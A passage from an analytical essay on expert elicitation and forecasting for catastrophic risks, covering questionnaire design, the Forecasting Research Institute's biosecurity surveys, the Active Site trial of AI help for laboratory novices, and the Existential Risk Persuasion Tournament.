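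Other evidence on length is less worrying. Sandelin (2022), in *Effects of questionnaire length*, cites several studies of web surveys in which length made no difference to participation when the invitation didn't mention it. That is little help in recruiting specialists, who need to know how much time to set aside. *Surely Shorter is Better?* reports a 2021 Austrian experiment in which a 35-minute questionnaire had only a slightly higher response rate than a 50-minute one.

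These were surveys of the public, and answering an attitude questionnaire is very different from estimating the parameters of a cyberattack. Specialists may be more interested in the questions, which would help them keep going, but each answer also takes more thought. Few of the specialists SaferAI approached took part, and half of those in Halstead and Righetti's worm study dropped out before the second wave, which suggests that the work was a burden. Neither study tried a shorter version, so they don't show how many more specialists it would have kept.

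### What effort and payment buy

Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that participants in geopolitical forecasting tournaments who updated their forecasts more often and spent more time on them tended to be more accurate. This is a correlation, and keen, well-informed people probably do both. Frequent updating also lets forecasters use the latest news. A panel that meets for one afternoon to discuss an unprecedented attack won't get that benefit, however hard its members work.

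An organiser can reward accuracy and honesty by tying the fee to a proper scoring rule, but this pays experts very little for thinking harder about a small probability. Suppose the fee for each question is $100 × (1 − Brier score). An expert who believes 5% but carelessly writes 10% loses an average of (0.10 − 0.05)² × $100, or 25 cents. In the earlier example of 100 events, the forecaster who could tell the riskier events from the safer ones scored 0.0675 instead of 0.09. That improvement would earn them an extra $2.25 per question, so an hour's research on each would hardly be worthwhile.

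A single prize for the best score offers more money for success but can encourage experts to exaggerate. An expert who expects to finish in the middle of the panel may have a better chance of winning with extreme answers, which could turn out to be right by luck.

Payment also can't correct a mistake that the expert sincerely believes. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) describe research in which people were wrong about 20% of the time when they said they were certain, yet were willing to bet money on those answers. The questions tested general knowledge, so the result doesn't show how specialists would respond to payment by score.

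For safety questions, the organiser can usually score only the test questions. Experts who are paid by score and can recognise the test questions have a reason to work hard on those and hurry through the target questions. A flat fee, such as the $1,000 offered to each member of the Lake Erie panel, removes this incentive, but it pays the same for a careless answer as for a careful one.

Directing respondents' effort may be more useful than paying for more of it. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat and colleagues had people list reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one and giving a probability. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff say this was moderately successful at reducing overconfidence. They also report that neither training nor better task design had made people more sensitive to difficulty.

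### When the most informative question goes unanswered

Expected information gain is usually calculated on the assumption that the expert will answer. But the question that would teach the analyst most may be an obscure technical one that most experts skip. In the earlier example of a breach with two equally likely explanations, an answer that was right 90% of the time was worth 0.53 bits. Suppose that only a difficult question gets answers that good, while an easier one gets answers that are right 80% of the time and worth 0.28 bits. If experts answer the difficult question 30% of the time and the easier one 90% of the time, the expected gains are:

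- Difficult question: 0.30 × 0.53 = 0.16 bits.
- Easier question: 0.90 × 0.28 = 0.25 bits.

The easier question is the better choice unless at least 47% of experts would answer the difficult one.

Forcing everyone to answer, with no "I don't know" option, would make the question less informative. If the 70% who would have skipped the difficult question guess at random instead, only 62% of all the answers point to the right explanation. An analyst who can't tell the guesses from the other answers gains just 0.04 bits, about a quarter of what the question yields when experts may skip it.

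Overconfidence also makes hard questions look more informative than they are. Koriat and colleagues report that answers given with 90% confidence are typically right only about 75% of the time. An analyst who accepts the 90% figure would calculate that the answer provides 0.53 bits of information, but at 75% accuracy it provides 0.19.

The best evidence from real specialists comes from the myeloma study. Choosing questions by how likely they were to get an answer worked better for the senior researcher, while choosing them by expected information gain worked better for the doctoral candidate. Neither measure is enough on its own, and an obvious solution is to multiply the two.

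Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, do exactly that. Their aim is to estimate what share of a population would choose each of seven products. Each question shows a respondent some of the products and asks which they prefer, which gives 120 possible questions. An answer chosen from a longer list can tell the analyst more, but a longer list also takes more effort to read and may put people off. The software scores each question as

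expected information gain × estimated chance of a reply.

For each list length, the software starts with a guess about the chance of a reply and updates it as people answer or decline. If the initial guess carries the weight of one reply and one refusal, and three of the next ten people answer, the new estimate is (1 + 3) / (2 + 10), or 33%. A refusal changes this estimate but not the software's estimates of people's preferences.

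Fukuda and Inoue tested the method on simulated respondents, with 100 questions in each run. These are the final squared errors:

| Way of choosing questions | Error |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.0130 |
| Information gain alone | 0.0152 |
| Information gain × chance of a reply, checking every question | 0.0119 |
| Information gain × chance of a reply, checking about two-thirds | 0.0117 |

Choosing questions by information gain did about 16% worse than choosing at random when it ignored the probability of a reply, while allowing for that probability reduced the error by around 10%. The smaller search can't find higher-scoring questions than the full one, so its slightly lower error is probably due to chance. Fukuda and Inoue don't report how much the errors vary between runs, so the 10% improvement could also be partly due to chance.

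In the simulation, the chance of a reply depends only on the length of the list, so a refusal reveals nothing about the person's views. On a real panel, an expert might decline to estimate the damage from an attack because the evidence is poor, or because the honest answer is alarming and confidential. If the experts who expect the most damage are the ones who decline, the remaining answers will be too low. A panel of nine would also provide few replies from which to learn what kinds of question people skip.

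Analysts can account for time as well. *Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) reports two adaptive experiments with 200 participants in total. In one, choosing test items by information gain reduced the number of items needed to measure a person's ability by 30–40%. The method can also penalise slow items, so that the software gradually stops using those that take too long. If the difficult question about the breach took 15 minutes and the easier one took five, the easier one would provide nearly five times as much information per minute.

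Choosing questions by any such score favours convenient ones. In a safety study, the step that nobody wants to estimate may be the one that determines the risk, so a low reply rate can be a reason to rewrite the question rather than drop it. Hanea and Nane warn that unfamiliar wording makes questions much harder, for example when the analyst asks for the inverse of the ratio that experts normally use. The trial run they recommend can reveal such wording and show how long the questionnaire takes.

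### Order, practice and sharing the work

The experiments support some common design choices better than others:

| Design choice | Evidence in these studies | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the questionnaire short | More people start, and answers get worse towards the end | The public |
| Put important questions early | Indirect, from the decline in later answers | The public |
| Train people with feedback on hundreds of questions | Less overconfidence, but no more sensitivity to difficulty | The public |
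| Ask for reasons for and against | Moderately less overconfidence | People answering general-knowledge questions |
| Weigh information against the chance of a reply | Lower error than random choice | Simulated respondents |
| Mix test and target questions | None | |
| Use a few warm-up questions | None | |
| Split the questions among experts | None | |

If experts answer all the test questions first, the analyst measures their performance while they are fresh, then applies the resulting weights to answers they give when they are tired. Hanea and Nane suggest fatigue as a reason to mix test and target questions in random order. Mixing would also make it harder for experts to save their effort for the questions that count towards their score. But organisers could no longer show experts their test results before they start on the target questions, and that feedback might improve their answers.

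Warm-up questions at least let experts get used to giving quantiles. Hanea and Nane report that some organisers take them from the subject of the study, and others from an unrelated one, such as the weather, so that experts can concentrate on expressing uncertainty. If practice mainly teaches people a general level of confidence, as the 1980 results suggest, the warm-up questions should be about as hard as the targets, because a few easy ones could make experts overconfident. Two or three questions may also be too few to teach anything, since the trained group had answered at least 600.

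Splitting the questions among experts reduces each expert's work without dropping any questions. If each of SaferAI's nine experts had made 25 estimates per round instead of 50, every question would still have had four or five answers. If the experts' errors were independent, the typical error of the average would rise by about 41%. If half the variance in their errors came from mistakes they all shared, it would rise by only about 5%, because averaging more answers doesn't reduce shared errors.

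Splitting the questions among experts makes the experts harder to compare, since someone with easier questions will tend to look less overconfident. It also means the analyst can't take the estimates for all the factors in a simulated attack from one person, which is what SaferAI did. Both problems would be reduced by giving everyone the questions about the most uncertain factors and dividing up the rest. For a study that spans several disciplines, Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels with their own test questions.

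## Biosecurity forecasts checked against a laboratory trial

Researchers can rarely check experts' forecasts about AI risk against a controlled experiment, but they have done so once in biosecurity. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that develops forecasting methods, ran two surveys. In the first, respondents estimated how much more likely an epidemic would become if language models gained certain abilities. In the second, they predicted how much such models would help beginners in a laboratory, and later learned the experiment's result.

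### Risk on the condition of a capability

The first survey had 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 59% of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

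The experts then estimated the probability of an epidemic under each of 13 scenarios about what AI could do. In one, an AI tested in the first quarter of 2026 matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. For that scenario, the median expert put the probability at 1.5%, five times the baseline. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

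These are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if a stated event happens. They are attractive because a company or regulator can decide what a test result would mean before anyone knows it.

An expert's conditional and unconditional forecasts have to fit together. If C is the capability and E is the epidemic, then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(E | not C).

An expert who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% given the capability must, to be consistent, put the chance of the capability arriving by the stated date at no more than 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. If the expert thinks that chance is 10%, the risk without the capability has to be about 0.17%. Group medians can break this rule even when every expert is consistent, since the median answers to two questions may come from different people. The rule is still a quick check on each individual's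 answers.

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% also reflects more than the capability itself. Someone who imagines an AI matching top virologists in early 2026 will probably infer that AI is progressing quickly and will be better at many other things by 2028, and the conditional forecast includes the effect of those inferences.

The same applies to what respondents said about safeguards. When they imagined an AI that enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if models were proprietary and protected against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse), and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Going by the medians, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Some of that reduction could be because a world that passes such laws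 is likely to be more careful in other ways. The reduction also depends on how well the measures work in practice, which is much harder to specify in a survey question.

### The capability that came early

Most respondents did not expect an AI to match the virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. By then, AI could probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological threats, which was a second capability in the survey.

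If the experts meant their conditional forecasts literally, their median estimate for 2028 should now be around 1.5%. No one has reported asking them again, but the institute's second survey, which began after August 2025, included a similar question. The median answer was 0.3%, even though an outbreak could also qualify by causing $1 trillion in damage.

The two panels were different, so this doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent. The later respondents may have given companies credit for new safeguards, or not known about the test result. They may also have decided that a test an AI could pass so soon was a poor measure of danger. That would be sensible, and it points to a weakness of conditional forecasts, because the way a condition comes true can change what people think it means. An analyst who put 1.5% into a risk model in April 2025 would have been using five times the later panel's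 figure.

### A trial with 153 beginners

A model that passes a written test may not be able to help someone do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran to measure such help. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks with low-risk materials, in 39 four-hour sessions. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks, which stood in for steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

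The trial randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the safety filters off. Neither group could ask a person for advice. The scientists who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

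Other measures favoured the group with AI, which did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through the steps of nearly all of them. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a model that pooled the tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect.

### What the forecasters had expected

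For the institute's second survey, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the trial's results before they were available. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions. The table also includes the rates that the trial's planners had assumed when they chose the number of participants.

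| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 47 specialists | 20% | 40% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The overall forecast of 12% for the group without AI was reasonable. If the true success rate had been 12%, five or fewer of the 76 people would have succeeded about 9% of the time. Chance can't explain the miss for the group with AI. If the true rate had been the forecast 27%, four or fewer of the 77 people would have succeeded about once in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have happened only about once in 300.

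The trial is good evidence that the forecasters overestimated how many percentage points AI would add to the success rate. Their overall medians imply 15 points, while a rough calculation from the trial's counts suggests that AI could have added up to about 6. It is less clear that they overestimated how many times more likely AI would make success, because their ratio of 2.3 is inside the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. They were plainly wrong about how many beginners would succeed with AI, but they may have been only somewhat wrong about the ratio.

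The virologists look much better on the ratio. Their medians imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, which is close to the pooled estimate of 1.4 and lower than the other groups' figures. A ratio of two medians is a crude summary of 17 people's views, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that they mainly misjudged beginners rather than AI. Virologists do this kind of work routinely and may have forgotten how hard it is at first.

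Although the planners had consulted experts and run pilots, their assumptions were further from the results than the forecasters' medians. They expected growing cells in the laboratory to be hard to learn without a teacher, but 55% of the people without AI managed it. The other two core tasks were much harder than they expected.

The results also show the danger of multiplying probabilities as if tasks were independent. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports success rates of 55%, 18% and 12% for the three core tasks without AI. Their product is 1.2%, or about one of the 76 people in that group, but five completed all three. People who were good at one task were evidently more likely to be good at the others, and participants could start one of the tasks only after succeeding at another. So a forecaster who knew all three rates exactly and multiplied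 them would have been too low by a factor of more than five. The cyber risk models that assume independence between steps could go wrong in the same way.

### Superforecasters against specialists

Earlier evidence on whether generalists or specialists make better forecasts in biology was scant and slightly favoured superforecasters, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Part of it came from economic development, where superforecasters had been better than academics at giving ranges for the effects of aid programmes. The question matters because the two groups can disagree greatly. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* covers a 2022 tournament in which the median superforecaster gave human extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 a 0.01% chance and the median biosecurity expert gave it 1%, though very few such experts took part.

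In the trial survey, the superforecasters' medians were closest to the results, followed by the biosecurity experts' and then the virologists'. The differences are statistically weak. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, and the superforecasters with all the specialists, on forecasts of success with and without AI. The smallest of the four p-values was 0.065, for the virologists' forecast with AI. For superforecasters against specialists, the p-values were 0.24 with AI and 0.73 without it.

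Parry and colleagues also used the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new samples from the actual respondents to see how much the result depends on who took part. The three groups stayed in the same order in more than 75% of the samples. The researchers call this order robust, which seems a little strong given that it could have changed in up to a quarter of the samples.

To find the most accurate individuals, they ranked everyone on 12 questions whose answers the trial had settled. They used s-scores, which reward quantile forecasts for being both accurate and informative. A common rule of this type charges an expert for the distance between each quantile and the true value, and charges more when the truth falls on the side the expert thought less likely. Take the true success rate of 5.2%:

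- An expert with a 90% quantile of 30% pays 0.1 × 24.8, or about 2.5 points.
- An expert with a 90% quantile of 60% pays 0.1 × 54.8, or about 5.5 points.
- An expert with a 10% quantile of 10% pays 0.9 × 4.8, or about 4.3 points.

The last expert's quantile is less than 5 points from the true rate, but the expert had given only a 10% chance to a rate below that quantile.

The top 15 people in this ranking were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of no virologist reaching the top 15 would be about 1.5%, which is stronger evidence of a difference than the p-values above. However, the cut-off at the top fifth was arbitrary, as Parry and colleagues acknowledge, and a different one might have included a virologist.

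A bigger limitation is that all 12 questions came from the same trial. Most of the tasks were harder than people expected, so anyone who tended to give low numbers would have done well on many of the questions. Twelve questions about 12 unrelated trials would be much better evidence of skill. Even the Classical Model's test questions for a single panel usually cover more varied quantities.

The superforecasters may simply give lower probabilities than specialists to most unusual events. This habit helps when such events mostly don't happen, as it did here, but it would have hurt in the first survey, where respondents estimated how soon AI would match a team of virologists. The superforecasters did no better than the specialists on that question, and both groups have a mixed record on forecasting AI progress more generally.

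### From the trial to an epidemic

Respondents to the second survey also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18% and disagreed nearly as much.

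Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 best predictors.

The small change in the outbreak forecasts is defensible, because people in 2028 will not be using models from 2025, and an outbreak depends on much more than whether beginners can do laboratory work. Respondents thought success in the trial would be closely related to success at making influenza virus, and they lowered their forecasts of that ability by much more than their forecasts of an outbreak.

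The answers also became much closer together, which Parry and colleagues think happened because the experts saw the results and one another's forecasts. Only the results were evidence about the world, and the survey can't separate their effect from that of the forecasts. SaferAI's malware pilot showed that agreement after a discussion can mean very little.

The respondents also estimated the risk of an outbreak if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the people with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did while the rate without AI stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if 50% did. The last figure is close to the 1.25% from the first survey, where the imagined AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. However, the same institute wrote both sets of questions, and similar questions can produce similar answers whether or not they are right.

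Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, likewise linked a hypothetical trial result to a yearly risk, but only for epidemics started deliberately by a lone attacker. The threshold required a trial to show that AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. Righetti estimated that crossing this threshold would raise the yearly risk from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure. The medians from six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the estimate were 0.1% and 0.6%.

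A real trial can at least show whether a threshold like this has been met. The mid-2025 models very probably had not met the laboratory part, since a gain of 10 percentage points looks too large to fit Active Site's data, and the trial's tasks were easier than making influenza. The trial did not test the step from meeting the threshold to the 1.0% forecast.

The trial checked forecasts about an intermediate result, how beginners perform. This is useful because any estimate of the risk depends on the number of people with the necessary skill, and specialists had disagreed sharply about that number. But someone could be right about how beginners perform and badly wrong about how many people want to cause an epidemic. The best predictors also gave lower outbreak forecasts, but this is not much evidence that lower forecasts are more accurate, since a general habit of giving low numbers would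 produce both a good score on the trial and a low outbreak forecast.

The outbreak forecasts themselves will remain almost untested even after 2028, because a year without an outbreak would be only about 1.01 times as likely with a risk of 0.3% as with a risk of 1.5%.

### Errors in opposite directions

In the first survey, the respondents thought AI would take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test. In the second, they thought AI would help beginners in a laboratory more than it apparently did. No simple correction, such as assuming that experts always underestimate AI, would have fixed both mistakes.

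Both errors could come from believing that doing well on the test requires much the same ability as being useful in a laboratory. Someone who believed this would expect AI to reach a high score late, and to give a lot of practical help once it did. The second panel may also have overreacted to the news that AI was ahead of schedule. The surveys had different respondents, so the published results can't show which explanation is right.

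Other experiments also show a gap between tests and practice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners spent up to 13 hours on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. With AI, they beat the experts' scores on several sets of problems. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), they were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners who had only the internet. This is far more than the 1.4 times that Hong and colleagues estimate for laboratory tasks, though accuracy on questions and completion of a practical task are different measures.

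One common explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that people can't learn from text. This is probably part of the answer, since participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause when they reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

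In one of the three core tasks, they looked at a planning step that participants could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having got this step right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them used a workable plan. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% when all 56 are counted. The 29 may have been more capable to begin with, so better advice would not necessarily have brought everyone else up to 41%. Still, the models often gave bad advice, so poor manual skill is unlikely to explain the whole result.

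### Newer models

All of these results concern models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Participants also had GPT-5, but only for about the last two weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes they found, and handle badly written questions better. They conclude that future trials could find a larger effect, though in November 2026 they still described this as a possibility rather than a result from a new laboratory trial.

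METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published reflections by one of the trial's researchers. The researcher recommends running such trials about every six months, since four new leading models came out during this one. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to a major biology benchmark, and took four people more than a year. Finding people who can run a trial is a bigger obstacle than money. Trials with trained biologists would be even harder to run, and the results for beginners may not apply to biologists. The researcher also warns that a trial may underestimate what people could do once they have learned to use the models well. Here, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

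Parry and colleagues have already collected forecasts for a repeat of the trial. After seeing the 2025 results, the median respondent predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial, and 11% in a 2030 one. Half of the predictions for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%. This close agreement suggests that most respondents added a little to the 2025 result of 5.2%, which is reasonable if progress is gradual. The respondents did not allow for the mistakes in the models' advice, because Rodriguez and colleagues had not yet published their analysis. If the true rate were 7%, the chance of 12 or more successes in a group of 77 would be below 1%, so a repeat of the same size could reveal a large error in this forecast.

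## Long-run risk forecasts and the short-run questions used to test them

The biosecurity forecasters waited months for the result of the laboratory trial. People who estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 may never learn the outcome, and nobody could score their forecasts if extinction happened. The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for earlier tests in two ways. It has checked whether people with a good record on short-run questions favour a particular view of the long-run risk, and it has searched for near-term events that would change people's minds about that risk.

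### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament had four stages, and in the first, each participant made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes. Later, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate, after which participants revised their individual forecasts. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

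The experts and superforecasters mostly didn't agree, although the hope, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. For extinction caused by AI, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) report in *Conditional Trees* a median of 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

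In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, as the institute found. In relative terms, the experts' figure for engineered pathogens was about 100 times the superforecasters', compared with about eight times for AI and seven times for nuclear war (0.55% against 0.074%). People who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give high risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons. So part of the disagreement seems to be about how fragile the world is rather than about AI in particular.

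Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

Drop-out may have contributed. Readers of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If those rates apply to everyone who started, about 65 superforecasters and 44 experts remained, so superforecasters outnumbered experts by three to two in the merged teams. Several participants also described the work as tedious. One recalled spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for comments and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. Another thought comment threads were a poor way to argue about such complicated subjects and would have preferred calls.

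The experts were not a random sample of their fields either. About 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about existential risk, so this could have raised the experts' median, although it doesn't show that they were wrong.

A more basic worry is that people may not be able to put meaningful numbers on such unlikely events. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because the experts had mostly thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is reasonable, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still be a factor of 1,000,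 far more than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

### Paying for answers that come too late

An organiser can pay for accuracy on a question about 2024. For questions about 2100, the institute also had people predict one another's forecasts, and it experimented with bonuses for those who did this well and wrote persuasive reasons. Paying people for how closely they predict others' answers is called reciprocal scoring, and it lets the organiser pay as soon as the forecasts are in. The idea is that if everyone else is trying to work out the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to try to work it out too.

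The weakness is that the payment doesn't depend on the truth. Suppose an organiser pays two forecasters $100 each, minus a penalty that grows with the distance between their answers. They get the full $100 whether they both say 10% or both say 0.01%. They could match their answers by each aiming for the truth, but they could also both choose a round number or a well-known published estimate. An expert with evidence that few others have seen would be paid most for leaving it out of their forecast, unless they could persuade the others of it first. A bonus for persuasive reasons gives such an expert an incentive to share the evidence, but it also rewards people who are persuasive and wrong.

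The participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. The scoring could have produced this pattern, so it may not be evidence that the lower estimates are more accurate. People tend to assume that others think roughly as they do. Suppose the median forecast is 1%, and each person guesses a figure partway between the median and their own estimate. Someone whose own estimate is 16% might guess 4%, an error of 3 points, while someone whose estimate is 0.06% might guess 0.25%, an error of less than 1 point. When errors are measured in percentage points, the more worried person scores worse at predicting others' views, whichever of them is right about the risk.

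### The first 38 answers

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and these experts did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

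Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This is a reason to be cautious in interpreting the rules' success, because the no-change rule would give extinction a probability of zero every year and would seem accurate until extinction happened.

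The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but not that they beat the trend. This advantage over individuals is harder to use on the long-run questions, because when two groups hold opposite views, the median depends mainly on how many people the organiser recruited from each.

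The biggest surprises were in AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
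| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. Their near tie with the experts overall may therefore partly reflect the mix of questions. A tournament with more questions on AI and fewer on climate would probably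 have favoured the experts.

### Accuracy and views on long-run risk

The institute had hoped to use these scores to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. If the people who were most accurate about 2024 had mostly given low risks for 2100, that would have been some reason to believe the low figures. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A decision-maker therefore can't use the forecasters' records so far to choose between their long-run forecasts.

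This is only weak evidence that skill and long-run views are unrelated. Even with all 169 people in the calculation, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Thirty-eight questions also measure skill imperfectly, and noise in the measurement pulls any real correlation towards zero. The participants were all fairly good forecasters by the public's standards, so their skill varied less. The result also doesn't make 3% and 0.38% equally credible as estimates of extinction from AI. It removes one possible reason for preferring either estimate, but doesn't change the arguments or other evidence.

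The experts did better on the AI questions, which someone interested mainly in AI might reasonably consider alone. The four outcomes were not independent, since language models improved faster than expected at everything at once. Counting them as one surprise and using the averages, what happened was about 2.5 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the probabilities in the table, as if the outcomes were independent, would raise that ratio to about 65. The lower figure modestly favours the experts' view of AI progress. It bears on extinction only if faster progress makes extinction much more likely, and the two groups disagree about whether it does.

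More questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The experts gave a "yes" nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but the superforecasters gave a "no" only 1.09 times as much as the experts, so a "no" would barely help to distinguish the two groups. The institute will also be able to use the 2030 answers to check whether people who forecast well over two or three years still do so over eight, though that is far short of 2100.

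### Twenty-two people and one gap

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more concentrated version of the tournament, with 22 people and a single subject where the tournament's teams had dozens (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Eleven participants were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and 11 were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group were all experts, whom the project's funder and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy.

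The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. If those figures are typical, the project took about 1,200 hours of participants' time. Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

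Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so it is unlikely that they had simply misunderstood each other. The tournament's format is also a less likely explanation for the disagreement, since these participants had the calls and extra time that some people in the tournament had wanted.

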